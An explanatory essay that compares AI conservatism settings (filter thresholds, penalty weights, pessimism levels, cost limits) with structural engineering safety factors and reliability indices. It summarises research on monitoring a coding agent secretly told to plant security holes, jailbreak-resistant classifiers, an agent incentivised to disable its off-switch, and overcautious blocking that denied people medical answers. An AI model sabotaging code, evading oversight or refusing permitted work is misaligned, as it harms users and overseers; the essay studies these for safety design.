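# Who sets an AI system's conservatism parameter, and how it should be calibrated

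## What a conservatism parameter is

A conservatism parameter is an explicit setting that makes an AI system more cautious, and usually less useful. It can be a penalty weight, a pessimism level or a blocking threshold. At the strict end, the system takes its safe fallback, which is to refuse, stop or ask a person. Structural engineers use a comparable number, the factor of safety, and have argued for decades over what it should be and who should choose it.

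Gemini, Google's family of AI models, has a setting of this kind. Developers who build on Gemini can set a separate filter for each of several kinds of content, such as hate speech and harassment, to off, block few, block some or block most. The filter rates the probability that a piece of text is unsafe as negligible, low, medium or high. "Block few" stops only text rated high, while "block most" stops anything rated low or above, so it will catch more harmful text but also more text that was fine. Google's developer guide, *Safety settings*, gives the example of a video game, where developers may accept more "dangerous" dialogue than in other applications. For Gemini 2.5 and later models, the filters are off by default.

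A worked example for students from the American Institute of Steel Construction (AISC, 2023) uses a steel beam that spans 40 feet and carries two loads of 18 kips each (a kip is 1,000 pounds) plus a light load along its whole length. These loads produce a bending moment of 250 kip-feet at midspan, which the beam must be able to resist. The section being tried, a standard one called the W21×48, has a calculated strength of 442 kip-feet. The rules allow a designer to count on only that strength divided by 1.67, which is 265 kip-feet. The beam passes because 265 kip-feet is more than the required 250 kip-feet.

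If the rules required a factor of 2 instead, the same beam would count for 221 kip-feet and fail the check. The W24×55, which AISC uses in another example, would still pass with about 279 kip-feet. The stricter factor would therefore add 280 pounds of steel over the span, or about 15 percent. A developer who moves Gemini's filter from "block few" to "block most" makes a similar trade, because the stricter setting also blocks more harmless text.

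### The setting, the target level and the authority to choose

Three questions about the setting are easy to confuse: what its value is, what rate of failure or amount of expected harm it should achieve, and who may choose the value and the target. The factor of 1.67 is only a value. A designer can't learn from it how often beams of this kind fail, or how often they are allowed to fail.

*Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (Overman and Bayati, 2026) describes an AI system that keeps the setting separate from the target level. A strong AI agent proposes actions, and several weaker models score them. The system subtracts a penalty from each action according to how far its scores lie from those of the safe fallback, then takes the action with the best remaining total. The setting is the weight on that penalty, λ. The target level, α, is the highest violation rate the user will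 tolerate, where the violation rate is the share of actions that cause a defined and observed loss. The user chooses α, but nobody needs to know the right λ in advance, because an algorithm raises λ after losses and lowers it after safe actions so that the violation rate settles at or below α.

Google and app developers each control some of Gemini's safety filters, which have no stated target level. According to *Understand and configure safety settings*, a guide for Google's app-building platform Firebase, developers cannot switch off the built-in protections against severe harms such as child exploitation, cyberattacks and dangerous weapons. Developers control the other filters. They know which ratings the "block some" setting will stop, but they get no figure for how many harmful replies will still reach users.

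The position of the switch is also a poor guide to expected harm because the filter in the developer guide uses only the probability of harm, while expected harm depends on severity too. Google illustrates this with two sentences about a robot. "The robot punched me" might get the higher probability of being unsafe, although a reader might well think "The robot slashed me up" describes the worse event. Google Cloud's *Safety and content filters* describes the version for business customers, in which the default method for programmers also uses a severity score. So "block some" can stop different text in different Google products, and a setting's value means little unless one knows the mechanism behind it.

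Building codes also had settings for a long time without targets. Vrouwenvelder (2023), in *Target reliability in (building) codes of practice*, dates the first research on formal targets to the 1970s and finds none in codes before then. Köhler (2020), in *Reliability requirements for structural engineering decision making*, holds that when a target goes into a public standard, society is the decision maker and the code committee only represents it. The individual designer applies the factor but has no say in the target. In Gemini, by contrast, the person who builds the application changes the setting.

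### From the factor of safety to the reliability index

To set a target for a beam, engineers have to define failure. They first name a limit state, a condition in which the structure no longer does its job, such as collapse or excessive bending. They then compare the load, which is the effect of everything that acts on the beam, with the strength, which is what the beam can resist. *Probability-Based Load Criteria for Structural Design*, a short history by the engineer Bruce Ellingwood for the US standards institute NIST, defines failure as strength falling below load.

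The older way to keep load below strength was a factor of safety, a single number that sets the minimum ratio of calculated strength to calculated load. In Ellingwood's example, stress in the steel must stay below 60 percent of the stress at which steel yields, which implies a factor of 5/3, or about 1.67. He says the factor was a value judgement by the people who wrote the standard, based on past experience, and that no one knew the risk of failure.

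To know the risk one has to admit that load and strength are both uncertain. Snow, crowds and furniture vary, and so does steel. If both quantities have probability distributions, the failure probability is the chance that strength turns out lower than load. The reliability index, β, expresses the same thing as a distance. In the lecture notes Duke University's *Limit State, Reliability Index, and Safety Factors* (2026), the formula for normally distributed (bell-shaped) load and strength amounts to this:

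β = (mean strength − mean load) / √(variance of strength + variance of load)

The numerator is the average margin and the denominator is the combined uncertainty, so β is the number of units of uncertainty between the average case and failure.

β improves on the factor of safety because it accounts for how much strength and load vary. Consider a hypothetical beam with a mean strength of 400 and a mean load of 250, which gives a factor of safety of 1.6. If the standard deviations are 40 for strength and 30 for load, the combined standard deviation is 50 and β is 150/50, or 3.0. If the steel and loads are more variable, with standard deviations of 48 and 36, the combined standard deviation rises to 60 and β falls to 2.5. If they are less variable, with standard deviations of 32 and 24, β rises to 3.75. The factor of safety is 1.6 in all three cases, but the failure probability ranges from about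 6 in 1,000 when β is 2.5 to about 9 in 100,000 when β is 3.75.

The failure probability for a given β is the area in the tail of a standard normal distribution beyond β. *Reliability*, part of the Joint Committee on Structural Safety (JCSS) model code, instead defines β from the failure probability, so that the index also covers cases where load and strength are not normally distributed.

| Reliability index β | Failure probability |
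|---|---|
| 2.5 | about 6 in 1,000 |
| 3.0 | about 1 in 1,000 |
| 3.8 | about 7 in 100,000 |
| 4.2 | about 1 in 100,000 |
| 4.7 | about 1 in 1,000,000 |

The US Army Corps of Engineers uses the same conversion, and its *ETL 1110-2-547* also rates a β of 4 as "good", 3 as "above average" and 2.5 as "below average". Unlike the probabilities, these ratings don't follow from arithmetic.

A value of β is meaningful only for a stated period of time. The Eurocodes, Europe's common building codes, give ordinary houses and offices a β of 4.7 for one year and 3.8 for fifty years, which Holický (2017), in *Reliability Required for Heritage Structures*, points out are the same level of reliability. A β of 4.7 corresponds to a 1.3 in a million chance of failure each year, which adds up over fifty years to about 6.5 in 100,000, or a β of 3.8. (The sum assumes that failures in different years are independent,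 which is reasonable when varying loads such as wind or traffic are the main danger.) Comparing values for different periods can make the less strict of two codes look stricter. JCSS's *Target Reliability* recommends a one-year β of 4.2 for the most common design situation. Over fifty years that comes to roughly 3.2, which is less strict than the Eurocodes' 3.8. Köhler therefore requires a design's β and its target to refer to the same period.

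The same mistake is easy to make with AI. With a violation rate of only 1 in 100,000 per action, an agent that takes 1,000 actions a day would reach its first violation after about 100 days on average.

All these figures are notional failure probabilities, which come from a model and need not match the rate at which real buildings fall down. JCSS states that its values apply to structures as designed, not as built, and exclude failures from human error. A setting chosen to meet a target can also miss it. *Lifetime and annual structural reliability implicitly required by the Eurocodes* calculates the reliability of a large range of designs that follow the Eurocodes' rules. The average was generally above the target, but the scatter was wide and a non-negligible share of designs fell short. JRC, the European Commission's research centre, compared building parts designed under the choices that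 the codes leave to each country. It found values of β from 2.9, for a composite floor slab in Latvia, to 6.8, for a masonry wall in the United Kingdom. These values correspond to failure probabilities of 2 in 1,000 and a few in a trillion.

### Does caution have to cost anything?

We should expect a trade-off between caution and performance because a cautious system chooses from only some of the actions open to an unrestricted one, so its best option can at best equal the unrestricted system's. The online essay *There's probably a tradeoff between AI capability and safety* makes the more general claim that for almost any goal, and almost any agent that achieves it safely, another agent achieves more of it unsafely. The author thinks this probably holds under fairly weak assumptions but offers no proof. One reader linked the claim to the "alignment tax", a common name for what a system gives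 up to be safe. Another suggested that every agent below some threshold of capability is essentially safe, in which case the trade-off would only arise above that threshold.

Overman and Bayati measured this tradeoff in one setting. They had a coding agent write a thorough, a medium and a minimal patch for each of 300 real software problems. In about half the cases, they secretly told the agent to plant a security hole in the thorough patch. A system that always took the thorough patch solved 29.0 percent of the problems and let a planted hole through in 55.0 percent. With a target of 5 percent, holes got through in 5.0 percent of cases, and the share of solved problems fell to 14.3 percent. The safe fallback of always taking the minimal patch solved 12.0 percent.

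That looks like a large loss, though the experiment exaggerates it somewhat. A patch counted as a solution if it passed the project's tests, even if it had a hole in it, so the 29.0 percent includes work that no sensible user would want. The fallback was also weak by design. The agent got one to four rounds to write the minimal patch and nine to twelve to write the thorough one. With a better fallback, caution would have reduced the share of tasks solved by less.

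Whether safety trades off against usefulness therefore depends largely on whether failures count against usefulness. In structural design they usually do. The Duke University notes add the cost of building to the cost of failure multiplied by its probability. In their plotted example the total is lowest at a β of 2.7, so making the structure safer also lowers its total cost up to that point, and the trade-off starts only beyond it. NIST similarly says that a design with a failure probability well below the target is needlessly expensive.

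Even on a narrower view of usefulness, caution sometimes doesn't reduce it. Overman and Bayati also tested their method on text-based adventure games in which human annotators had marked acts such as deception and theft. In one game, a target of 15 percent reduced violations from 21.5 to 12.7 percent, while the average reward went from 54.0 to 55.5, a difference well within the variation between runs. They attribute this to ethical play often coinciding with high reward in that game. The result is consistent with the argument about smaller sets, because the agent chose by its own imperfect estimate of what was useful, and a restriction can remove mistakes along with opportunities. At a stricter target of 5 percent, the reward fell to 39.5, not far above the 35.0 of an agent that always took the safest action.

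The better reply to the trade-off argument is that some measures reduce uncertainty without changing the setting. In the invented example above, making the steel and loads less variable raised β from 3.0 to 3.75 without adding steel. The same is roughly true of AI oversight. Overman and Bayati prove that the penalty weight needed to rule out harmful actions is at most B/κ, where B is the largest advantage in usefulness that any action has over the fallback and κ is the smallest penalty score that any harmful action receives. If overseers get better at distinguishing harm from harmless novelty, so that κ doubles while the scores of harmless actions stay the same, half the weight is enough, and the penalty on harmless actions also halves.

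Such measures also cost money. JCSS accepts that inspection adds expense, but it also lowers uncertainty, which makes a higher reliability target worth paying for. Where load and strength each vary by less than about 10 percent, JCSS advises choosing the higher reliability because it takes very little effort to achieve. Where either varies by more than about 40 percent, as in many earthquake and accident cases, it recommends a lower target because a high one becomes prohibitively expensive. Applied literally to AI, that rule would give the least understood systems the most lenient targets.

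## Identifying the setting and what it changes

A conservatism parameter can be a blocking threshold, as in Gemini's filter, or a penalty weight, as in Overman and Bayati's system. It can also be the share of an agent's beliefs that the agent guards against, or a limit on the costs it may run up. These parameters have different effects when raised, and some are much easier to calibrate than others.

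### The pessimism level

*Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (Cohen and Hutter, 2020) presents an agent designed for situations in which nobody can list everything that might go wrong. The agent holds many world-models, each of which predicts the observations and rewards that would follow any series of actions. Each model is weighted by the agent's probability that the model is true, and the agent updates the weights as observations come in.

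To choose a plan, the agent ranks the models by weight and keeps them from the top down until their combined weight exceeds the pessimism level. For each possible plan, it finds the kept model in which that plan earns least. It then takes the plan with the best worst case.

Suppose there are only four world-models, with weights of 0.60, 0.30, 0.08 and 0.02. A familiar action earns 5 in all of them. A novel action earns 10 in the first, 8 in the second, −5 in the third and −1,000 in the fourth. (These rewards are invented. Cohen and Hutter's run from 0 to 1.)

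| Pessimism level | Models kept | Worst case of the novel action | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| below 0.60 | first | 10 | novel |
| 0.60 to just under 0.90 | first two | 8 | novel |
| 0.90 to just under 0.98 | first three | −5 | familiar |
| 0.98 or more | all four | −1,000 | familiar |

The agent switches to the familiar action at 0.90 because the third model is included at that level. The possible loss of 1,000 doesn't affect this switch. If the third model had predicted a gain of 6, the agent would have kept choosing the novel action up to 0.98. Guarding against a disaster that only one unlikely model predicts requires a pessimism level high enough to include that model.

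A pessimistic agent set to a low level can also be less cautious than an agent that maximises expected reward, so the low end of the scale is not a neutral starting point. The novel action's weighted average reward across the four models is −12, so the expected-reward agent would reject it. A pessimistic agent set to 0.50 would take it because that agent considers only the most probable model.

Pessimism discourages the agent from trying anything new, so Cohen and Hutter let it hand decisions to a mentor, who could be a human. At each step the agent randomly draws one world-model and one model of the mentor's behaviour, according to their weights, and calculates the reward the mentor would earn. It defers if this exceeds the best worst-case reward it could get by acting itself by more than a random margin, or if that worst-case reward is zero, the lowest possible.

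Cohen and Hutter prove that, as time goes to infinity, the agent's expected reward becomes at least as high as the mentor's and the probability that the agent defers approaches zero. They assume that the true world and the mentor's true behaviour are among the models.

The main safety theorem concerns events that have never happened. For any such event, a sufficiently pessimistic agent will probably never be the first to cause it, although the mentor still might. The designers need only a limit on how much computation it would take to check whether the event has occurred, not a definition of the event.

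The proof uses a copy of the true world-model with one change, which is that all reward stops forever once the event occurs. While the agent keeps this copy among its models, any plan that causes the event has a worst case of zero. The agent will then prefer another plan or defer. The probability that it nevertheless causes the event is at most

(1 − p) / w

where p is the pessimism level and w is the weight that the agent gave the copy at the start. If w is 1 in 1,000, a pessimism level of 0.99999 keeps the probability to 1 percent or less. If w is 1 in a million, the same guarantee takes a level of 0.99999999.

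Nobody knows w for a disaster that nobody has described. Experience is of limited help because the copy and the true model make identical predictions until the event happens. Cohen and Hutter suggest that a long period under the mentor could raise the true model's weight before the agent starts to act. But the copy's weight would rise in proportion, so the ratio between the two would stay the same.

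The agent is also an idealisation that nobody could run, except with very simple world-models. The pessimism level doesn't control how closely the agent imitates its mentor. In one of Cohen and Hutter's examples, the mentor picks heads or tails by tossing a fair coin, and heads gives twice the reward. The agent ends up choosing heads more than half the time at every pessimism level.

Michael Cohen acknowledges the main weakness in his 2020 forum post of the same title. He writes that he doesn't know how useful the agent would be at a level of pessimism where people could be confident it was safe, and that a more pessimistic agent needs more observations before it starts acting. Rohin Shah, who summarised the work for a newsletter on AI alignment, understood him to mean that such an agent may end up always deferring. That is compatible with the theorem that deferring dies out, because the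 theorem doesn't limit how long that takes, and the agent could keep asking its mentor for longer than anyone would want to use it.

### The penalty weight

Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency*, were worried about designers who specify the wrong goal. A factory robot might break expensive equipment because its reward made no mention of the equipment, and correcting the reward afterwards would not repair the damage. Their method, attainable utility preservation, gives the agent a set of auxiliary goals, which can be random. It then penalises any action that changes how well the agent could pursue them:

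adjusted reward = reward − λ × Σ |Qᵢ(action) − Qᵢ(nothing)| / Σ Qᵢ(nothing)

Here Qᵢ(action) is the future reward the agent could earn under auxiliary goal i if it took the action, and Qᵢ(nothing) is what it could earn if it did nothing for one step. The setting is λ, which Turner and colleagues suggest reading loosely as the designer's belief about how badly specified the reward might be.

Suppose the agent has two auxiliary goals and could earn 10 on each after doing nothing. After taking a shortcut through a shelf of vases, it could earn 6 on one and 9 on the other. The changes add up to 5 and the denominator is 20, so the penalty for the shortcut is 0.25λ. If the shortcut is worth 0.2 in reward, an agent that looks one step ahead takes it when λ is below 0.8 but not when λ is above 0.8. The formula counts gains as well as losses because otherwise an agent could disable its own off-switch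 without a penalty.

Turner and colleagues tested the method in five small grid worlds. In one, the agent had to reach a goal without pushing a crate into a corner, where it would be permanently stuck. An ordinary learning agent pushed the crate into the corner on its way to the goal. The agent with the penalty avoided this at the default λ of 0.67, and as few as five random auxiliary goals were enough.

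When the conservatism parameter λ was small, the agent caused side effects again, and when λ was above 1, it never reached the goal. Reaching the goal ended the episode and made every auxiliary goal unattainable, so the agent would have incurred the full penalty of λ for a reward of only 1. Turner and colleagues suggest starting with a high value and lowering it until the agent does something useful, so that the designer is less likely to release an agent that is not cautious enough.

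Developers can also use penalty weights to train language models. *Certifiable Safe RLHF* (2025) compared a weight that varied between 3 and 10 during training with a fixed weight of 30. With the lower weights, the model still gave many unsafe answers to jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's safeguards. With a weight of 30, all its answers were safe by the paper's measure, but the training also suppressed safe answers that might have been useful.

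### The blocking threshold

A classifier is a smaller model that scores each request or answer for danger, much as Gemini's filter does. A stricter threshold catches more harms but also causes more false alarms, and there can be a great many of these when harmful requests are rare.

Suppose that 100 of a million requests are harmful. A lenient threshold blocks 80 of them, along with 0.5 percent of the harmless requests, or about 5,000. A strict threshold blocks 95 of them, along with 5 percent of the harmless requests, or about 50,000. The strict threshold therefore blocks 15 more harmful requests and about 45,000 more harmless ones, or about 3,000 harmless requests for each additional harmful one.

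Researchers at Anthropic, which makes Claude, describe how they chose such thresholds in *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025). They used one classifier for what users typed and another for what the model wrote, and tried many combinations of the two thresholds. They kept the combination that caught the most jailbreaks while keeping false alarms under fixed caps, such as an increase of at most 0.5 percent on a set of real multi-turn chats. The refusal rate rose by 0.38 percentage points on a sample of 5,000 conversations with Claude.

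This is a sensible way to choose a threshold, but it limits the inconvenience and accepts whatever level of safety results. An engineer who designs to a target reliability starts with the required level of safety and accepts the inconvenience needed to reach it.

For Claude Fable 5, released in June 2026, Anthropic deliberately blocked many requests that were probably harmless. *Redeploying Fable 5* (Anthropic, 2026) calls these requests a safety margin, and says that a wider margin blocks more harmless requests but lets fewer harmful ones through. Anthropic reports that the safeguards triggered in less than 5 percent of sessions on average.

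A better classifier can reduce false alarms without letting many more harms through. In *BioFirewall* (2026), researchers asked several Claude models to screen biological sequences, some of them for toxins. Sonnet 5 refused 82.8 percent of the toxins and 37.6 percent of the harmless sequences. Opus 4.8 refused nearly as many toxins, 76.4 percent, but only 6.6 percent of the harmless sequences. (A refusal doesn't prove that the model recognised a toxin, but its effect on the user is the same.)

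Anthropic improved its biology classifier in August 2026 by rewriting the rules that distinguish harmless requests from dangerous ones and retraining the classifier on them. *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) reports that this cut biology-related interventions by about 85 percent in the company's tests. A more accurate classifier allows the same level of safety with fewer interventions on harmless requests, much as less variable steel allows engineers to use a smaller safety margin.

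### The cost limit

In constrained reinforcement learning, designers give an agent a cost signal as well as a reward. The cost might count collisions, for example. The agent has to earn as much reward as it can while its expected total cost stays within a limit, d. *Augmented Lagrangian Multiplier Network for State-wise Safety in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives the standard form of the condition, which amounts to

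E[c₀ + γc₁ + γ²c₂ + …] ≤ d

where c₀, c₁ and so on are the costs at successive steps, and γ is a number below 1 that makes later costs count for less.

The limit is a target level, and the setting is a penalty weight called a Lagrange multiplier. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes how the training algorithm raises this weight when the agent exceeds its cost budget, so that unsafe behaviour is penalised more heavily.

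Because the limit applies to an average, an agent can meet it and still cause a rare disaster. *CRAX* (2026), a benchmark for these methods, counts an agent as safe if its average cost per episode over 128 episodes is below 25. An agent with zero cost in 127 episodes and a cost of 3,000 in the last would pass.

Even so, a limit gives designers much more control than a fixed penalty. *HASARD* (2025) built six tasks on the engine of the video game Doom, including one in which the agent fires rockets at enemies and must avoid hurting neutral characters. It trained some agents with costs subtracted directly from the reward, and others to stay within a cost limit.

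The fixed penalty was too weak on the game's easiest level and far too strong on its hardest. On the easiest level, the agent with the fixed penalty had an average cost of 24.0, compared with 5.6 for an agent trained to meet the cost limit. On the hardest level, its cost was only 1.4, but it earned a reward of 3.9, compared with 34.9 for an agent with no penalty. The agent trained to meet the limit had a cost of 5.3 on the hardest level, close to its cost on the easiest, and earned a reward of 12.2.

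### What makes a setting possible to calibrate

For an AI system's conservatism setting to be usable, making it stricter should never increase harm. Engineers could not calibrate a load factor if raising it sometimes made buildings weaker. Someone must also be able to measure the setting's effect. Each value should mean the same thing after the model changes, and the strictest values must be safe.

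Blocking thresholds do best on direction. For any fixed set of requests, a strict threshold blocks everything that a lenient one blocks and usually more. For a penalty weight there is a short proof of something similar. Suppose that action A has the best total when the weight is λ₁, and action B has the best total at a higher weight, λ₂. If U is an action's usefulness and Δ its penalty score, then

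U_A − λ₁Δ_A ≥ U_B − λ₁Δ_B

U_B − λ₂Δ_B ≥ U_A − λ₂Δ_A

Adding the two lines gives (λ₂ − λ₁)(Δ_A − Δ_B) ≥ 0, so B's penalty score can't be higher than A's. Raising the weight therefore never leads to an action with a higher penalty score. Raising it reduces harm only to the extent that the score measures harm, which depends on the overseers or on the auxiliary goals.

The proof applies to a choice from a fixed list of actions, but when an agent is trained, a stricter limit may not make it safer. In *Human-aligned Safe Reinforcement Learning for Highway On-Ramp Merging in Dense Traffic* (2025), researchers trained a simulated car to join a busy highway under cost limits of 0.1, 0.05, 0.01 and 0.001. The average cost was lowest with the limit at 0.01 and higher at 0.001. Testing only the first three limits could reasonably have suggested that a tighter one would be safer still.

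Measurement is easiest for a system like Overman and Bayati's, where somebody observes each loss. It is nearly impossible for Cohen and Hutter's agent, because the events that matter have never happened and the guarantee depends on an unknown weight.

Classifiers are somewhere in between. A developer can estimate false alarms from a sample of ordinary traffic, but a harmful request that gets through may go unnoticed. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026) therefore reports how many high-risk vulnerabilities people found per thousand queries when asked to attack the system. That rate depends on the attackers' skill as well as the classifier's quality.

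The effect of a penalty weight, λ, depends on the scale of the reward. Turner and colleagues prove that a designer who multiplies the reward by some number must multiply λ by the same number to keep the same behaviour. Their default of 0.67 was for goals worth 1, so the equivalent for a goal worth 100 is 67.

In *Algorithm Distillation for Safe In-Context Reinforcement Learning* (2026), researchers tried eight weights between 0.3 and 1,000, looking for the one that gave the lowest violation rate without clearly reducing the reward. In one simulated driving task, none of the eight qualified, so they used 0.3, which came closest.

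A threshold has a similar problem, because a retrained classifier may score the same request differently. A more capable model can also do more damage with each request that gets through. Anthropic gave this kind of reason for choosing a wider safety margin for Fable 5.1, which is better at cyberattacks than its predecessor. The meaning of a cost limit is more stable, because a cost of 25 is the same amount whichever agent incurs it, as long as the designers don't change the cost signal.

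### When the safe fallback does harm

If the penalty weight is high enough, Overman and Bayati's system always chooses the fallback, provided that the overseers score every other action differently from it. An action they score the same as the fallback has a penalty of zero, whatever the weight.

Designers can also rule out the strictest settings by capping the weight. *Online Optimization for Offline Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2025) reports that a simulated drone's cost was more than 13 times the limit with a cap of 2, but about a quarter of the limit with a cap of 5.

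The larger assumption is that the fallback does no harm. Overman and Bayati's proof relies on this, and they acknowledge that such a fallback can be hard to find in some domains. In one of Turner and colleagues' grid worlds, for example, a vase travels along a conveyor belt and will be lost at the end unless the agent pushes it off. Their method never penalizes doing nothing, so with a large enough λ the agent would stand still and lose the vase. They also tested a variant that compared the world with how it would have been if the agent had never acted. In that variant, the agent saved the vase, collected its reward and then put the vase back on the belt.

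Refusing can do harm outside grid worlds too. When Anthropic launched Fable 5, it blocked almost all questions about biology because it feared someone might use the model to make a biological weapon. The block also affected people who wanted to understand their symptoms or lab results, and healthcare professionals with clinical questions. Anthropic reduced the harm by passing these questions to a less capable model, but a worse answer about a symptom can still hurt someone.

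In cybersecurity, Anthropic aims to block only those searches for software vulnerabilities that would find flaws other widely available models can't. It decided against blocking every search because defenders need to find flaws to fix them.

If refusals do harm, the strictest setting may not have the lowest expected harm. In the invented example of a million requests, the strict threshold prevented 15 more misses than the lenient one but blocked 45,000 more harmless requests. The strict threshold therefore does less total harm only if a miss is more than 3,000 times as harmful as a wrongful block. If a miss is 1,000 times as harmful, and a wrongful block counts as one unit of harm, the lenient threshold does 25,000 units of harm and the strict one does 55,000.

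## How building codes chose safety factors before they used probability

Engineers used safety factors for about 150 years before building codes had targets for setting them. Most structural codes relied on this method, called allowable stress design, until the 1960s.

Stress is force divided by the area it acts on. To check a beam, an engineer calculated the stress that loads in ordinary use would cause, assuming that the material stayed elastic, so that it would spring back when unloaded. The beam passed if this stress was below the allowable stress, a fixed fraction of the stress at which the material would yield or break.

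The fractions below come from *Development of a Probability Based Load Criterion* (1980), a report by Ellingwood and three other engineers for the National Bureau of Standards, now NIST.

| Material | Allowable stress | Implied factor of safety |
|---|---|---|
| Steel in "compact" beams | 0.66 of yield strength | 1.5 |
| Reinforcing steel, 1951 concrete code | 0.5 of yield strength | 2 |
| Concrete, 1951 concrete code | 0.225 to 0.45 of concrete strength | 2.2 to 4.4 |
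| Timber | 0.2 to 0.25 of the strength of small, flawless samples in short tests | 4 to 5 |

The last column exaggerates the differences between materials. A compact steel beam is stocky enough to yield without buckling and can carry some extra load after its outer edge first yields, so its real margin is more than 1.5. Real timber has knots and carries loads for years, so part of its factor of 4 or 5 presumably corrects for a test that is less demanding than real use. Beyond such corrections, the fractions reflected "the profession's feeling about the relative variability of various materials", according to the report.

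### Where the numbers came from

In *Structural Reliability Requirements*, Perel'muter (2015) traces safety factors to the French engineer Navier, who proposed in the 1820s that working stresses should be far below breaking stresses. William Rankine, a Scottish engineer, later considered a factor of 4 acceptable. Perel'muter calls the early factor a factor of ignorance, because nobody knew which unforeseen effects it covered or whether a smaller one would have been enough.

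Experience led engineers to lower the safety factor, though not steadily. Galambos's *History of Steel Beam Design* lists factors against yielding for American steel beams of 2.00 in 1890, 1.72 in 1918, 1.83 in 1923, 1.65 in 1936 and 1.67 in 1963. The 1923 figure comes from AISC's first specification. Galambos writes that after 13 years it had become apparent that 1.83 was too high, but he cites no failure rate in support. The 1936 factor may be partly a result of rounding. AISC raised the allowable stress from 18,000 to 20,000 pounds per square inch (psi), and dividing the steel's yield stress of 33,000 psi by 20,000 gives 1.65.

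Tochacek and Amrhein, in *Which Design Concept for Prestressed Steel*, explain the safety factor of 1.667 as allowing for steel that is 25 percent weaker than standard and loads that are 25 percent heavier, since 1.25/0.75 is 1.667. They describe these as the largest deviations to expect, but they don't give the probability of either or of both together. AISC had used almost the same factor since 1936, so this explanation may well have come after the number.

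Ellingwood, who called the factor of 5/3 a value judgement with an unknown risk, writes in his history for NIST that safety factors generally fell over the century as formal calculation spread. They probably also fell for reasons other than evidence about safety. Soviet engineers, for example, cut the main factor for steel from 1.7 to 1.5 in 1942, during the war.

Some rules became more lenient and then stricter again. Brown's *Steel design since 1932* compares successive British rules for beams that can buckle sideways. For one standard beam, the longest unsupported length at which a designer could use the full allowable stress rose from 3.3 metres in 1932 to about 5.5 metres in 1948. The 1969 edition returned to the 1932 limit, and a 1989 amendment was stricter still.

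Beckmann (1980) writes in *Safety factors* that the allowable stress took account of the chance of overload, the variability of materials and "past design tradition". He also describes an unwritten rule that a code committee must never be seen to reduce a factor of safety substantially. The American Institute of Steel Construction cut its factor by about 10 percent in 1936.

### Why judgement worked, and when it stopped

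Engineers' judgement had a good deal of evidence behind it. Ellingwood thinks judgement works well when technology is stable or changes slowly, because standards writers then have time to learn from experience. Engineers built many similar beams from the same grade of steel, and the public usually heard about it when a structure collapsed. Galambos argued in *Load Factor Design of Steel Buildings* (1972) that the probability of failure under AISC's rules must be at least acceptable, since nobody had made serious and consistent complaints about them.

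That is a reasonable inference about the kinds of building that already existed, but it doesn't show how much lower the factor could safely be, or whether the same factor would be enough for a new kind of structure.

The low stresses required by allowable stress design also kept floors from sagging or vibrating and kept cracks in concrete narrow, so designers seldom had to check for these problems and may not have noticed the benefit. Experienced engineers also knew things that some codes didn't state, such as that certain loads vary independently of others. Beckmann says these engineers used the method successfully for more than half a century, and that trouble came with a younger generation who respected the words of the code more than the advice of their elders.

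From about 1950, high-strength steel, prestressed concrete and other lightweight structures removed some of this hidden reserve. Galambos worked through the design of a two-span beam and found that the 1976 rules required about half as much steel as the 1923 rules. Only a small part of the reduction came from the lower factor of safety. The rest came from better theory, a wider range of steel sections and permission to count on strength that earlier rules had ignored. A factor of 1.67 in 1976 therefore came with a smaller hidden reserve than a similar factor had in 1936.

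Ellingwood writes that natural disasters, including the 1971 San Fernando earthquake, also revealed deficiencies in the codes of the time. He concludes that trial and error is no longer a defensible way to revise codes when technology changes quickly and an error may have unacceptable consequences.

AI developers have much less time to learn from experience. AISC had used its safety factor for 13 years when it decided the factor was too high, whereas Anthropic rewrote the rules for Fable 5's biology classifier about two months after releasing the model. Two months of use can reveal many false alarms, but probably not whether the classifier would stop a rare and determined attacker.

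### How a factor of 2 can become 1.2

A single safety factor can protect some structures better than others. The National Bureau of Standards illustrates this with two concrete roofs designed for the same snow, one heavy and one light. The heavy roof is less likely to fail because more of its load is concrete, and engineers can predict the weight of concrete much better than the weight of snow.

Suppose two roofs weigh 80 and 20 units, and the design snow load for each is 20 units. With a safety factor of 5/3, the heavy roof must hold 167 units including its own weight, which leaves room for 4.3 times the design snow load. The light roof must hold 67 units, which leaves room for only 2.3 times.

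The problem is worse when one load counteracts another. In the report's example, a tower's material breaks at 200 psi in tension and 1,800 psi in compression, so a safety factor of 2 allows stresses of 100 and 900 psi. The tower's weight puts its base under 400 psi of compression. Wind adds 500 psi of tension on the windward side and 500 psi of compression on the other.

On the windward side, the weight cancels most of the pull from the wind and leaves a net tension of 500 − 400 = 100 psi. On the other side, the compression is 400 + 500 = 900 psi. Both stresses are exactly at their limits, so the tower passes.

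If the wind load is 20 percent higher, the windward tension becomes 600 − 400 = 200 psi, which is the whole strength of the material. The net tension has doubled because the weight did not grow with the wind. The factor by which the wind load can rise before the tower cracks is

(tensile strength + compression from weight) / tension from wind = (200 + 400) / 500 = 1.2

The tower has a nominal factor of safety of 2, but its factor of safety against wind is only 1.2. Wind pressure rises with the square of wind speed, so a wind about 10 percent faster than the design wind would use up that margin.

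The report links this kind of failure to the Ferrybridge power station in Yorkshire, where three of eight cooling towers, thin concrete shells 375 feet high, collapsed in a gale on 1 November 1965. According to Grace's Guide's *Ferrybridge C Power Station*, the designers used wind speeds averaged over one minute and neglected shorter gusts. Grouping the towers together also made the wind on them worse. Such errors in the load are much more dangerous when the design depends on a small difference between wind and weight.

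The earlier record had given little warning. A week after the collapse, a minister told Parliament that no comparable accident had happened before, according to Hansard (1965), the official record of debates. In May 1966 another minister said that poor materials or workmanship were unlikely to have been the main cause, and described the design as "merely a prolongation upwards" of a type that had worked well at other stations (Hansard, 1966).

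Engineers had always extended their experience this way, but this time it did not carry over to larger cooling towers. Kraetzig (2005), in *Computational mechanics and natural-draft cooling towers*, reports that after towers began to exceed about 100 metres in the early 1960s, at least 10 out of roughly 100 were lost worldwide in less than 20 years. Hansard records that after the Ferrybridge inquiry, British authorities began examining every tower of 250 feet or more, at some 31 stations.

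Tochacek and Amrhein found a similar distortion in prestressed steel, which builders stress before it carries any load. A tight cable might squeeze a steel bar that the load will later stretch. If the squeeze equals the allowable stress, a nominal factor of 1.667 gives the bar a real factor against the load of only 1.33. The cable's real factor can be 3.0, because the prestress and the load both stretch it.

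### Separate factors, still chosen by judgement

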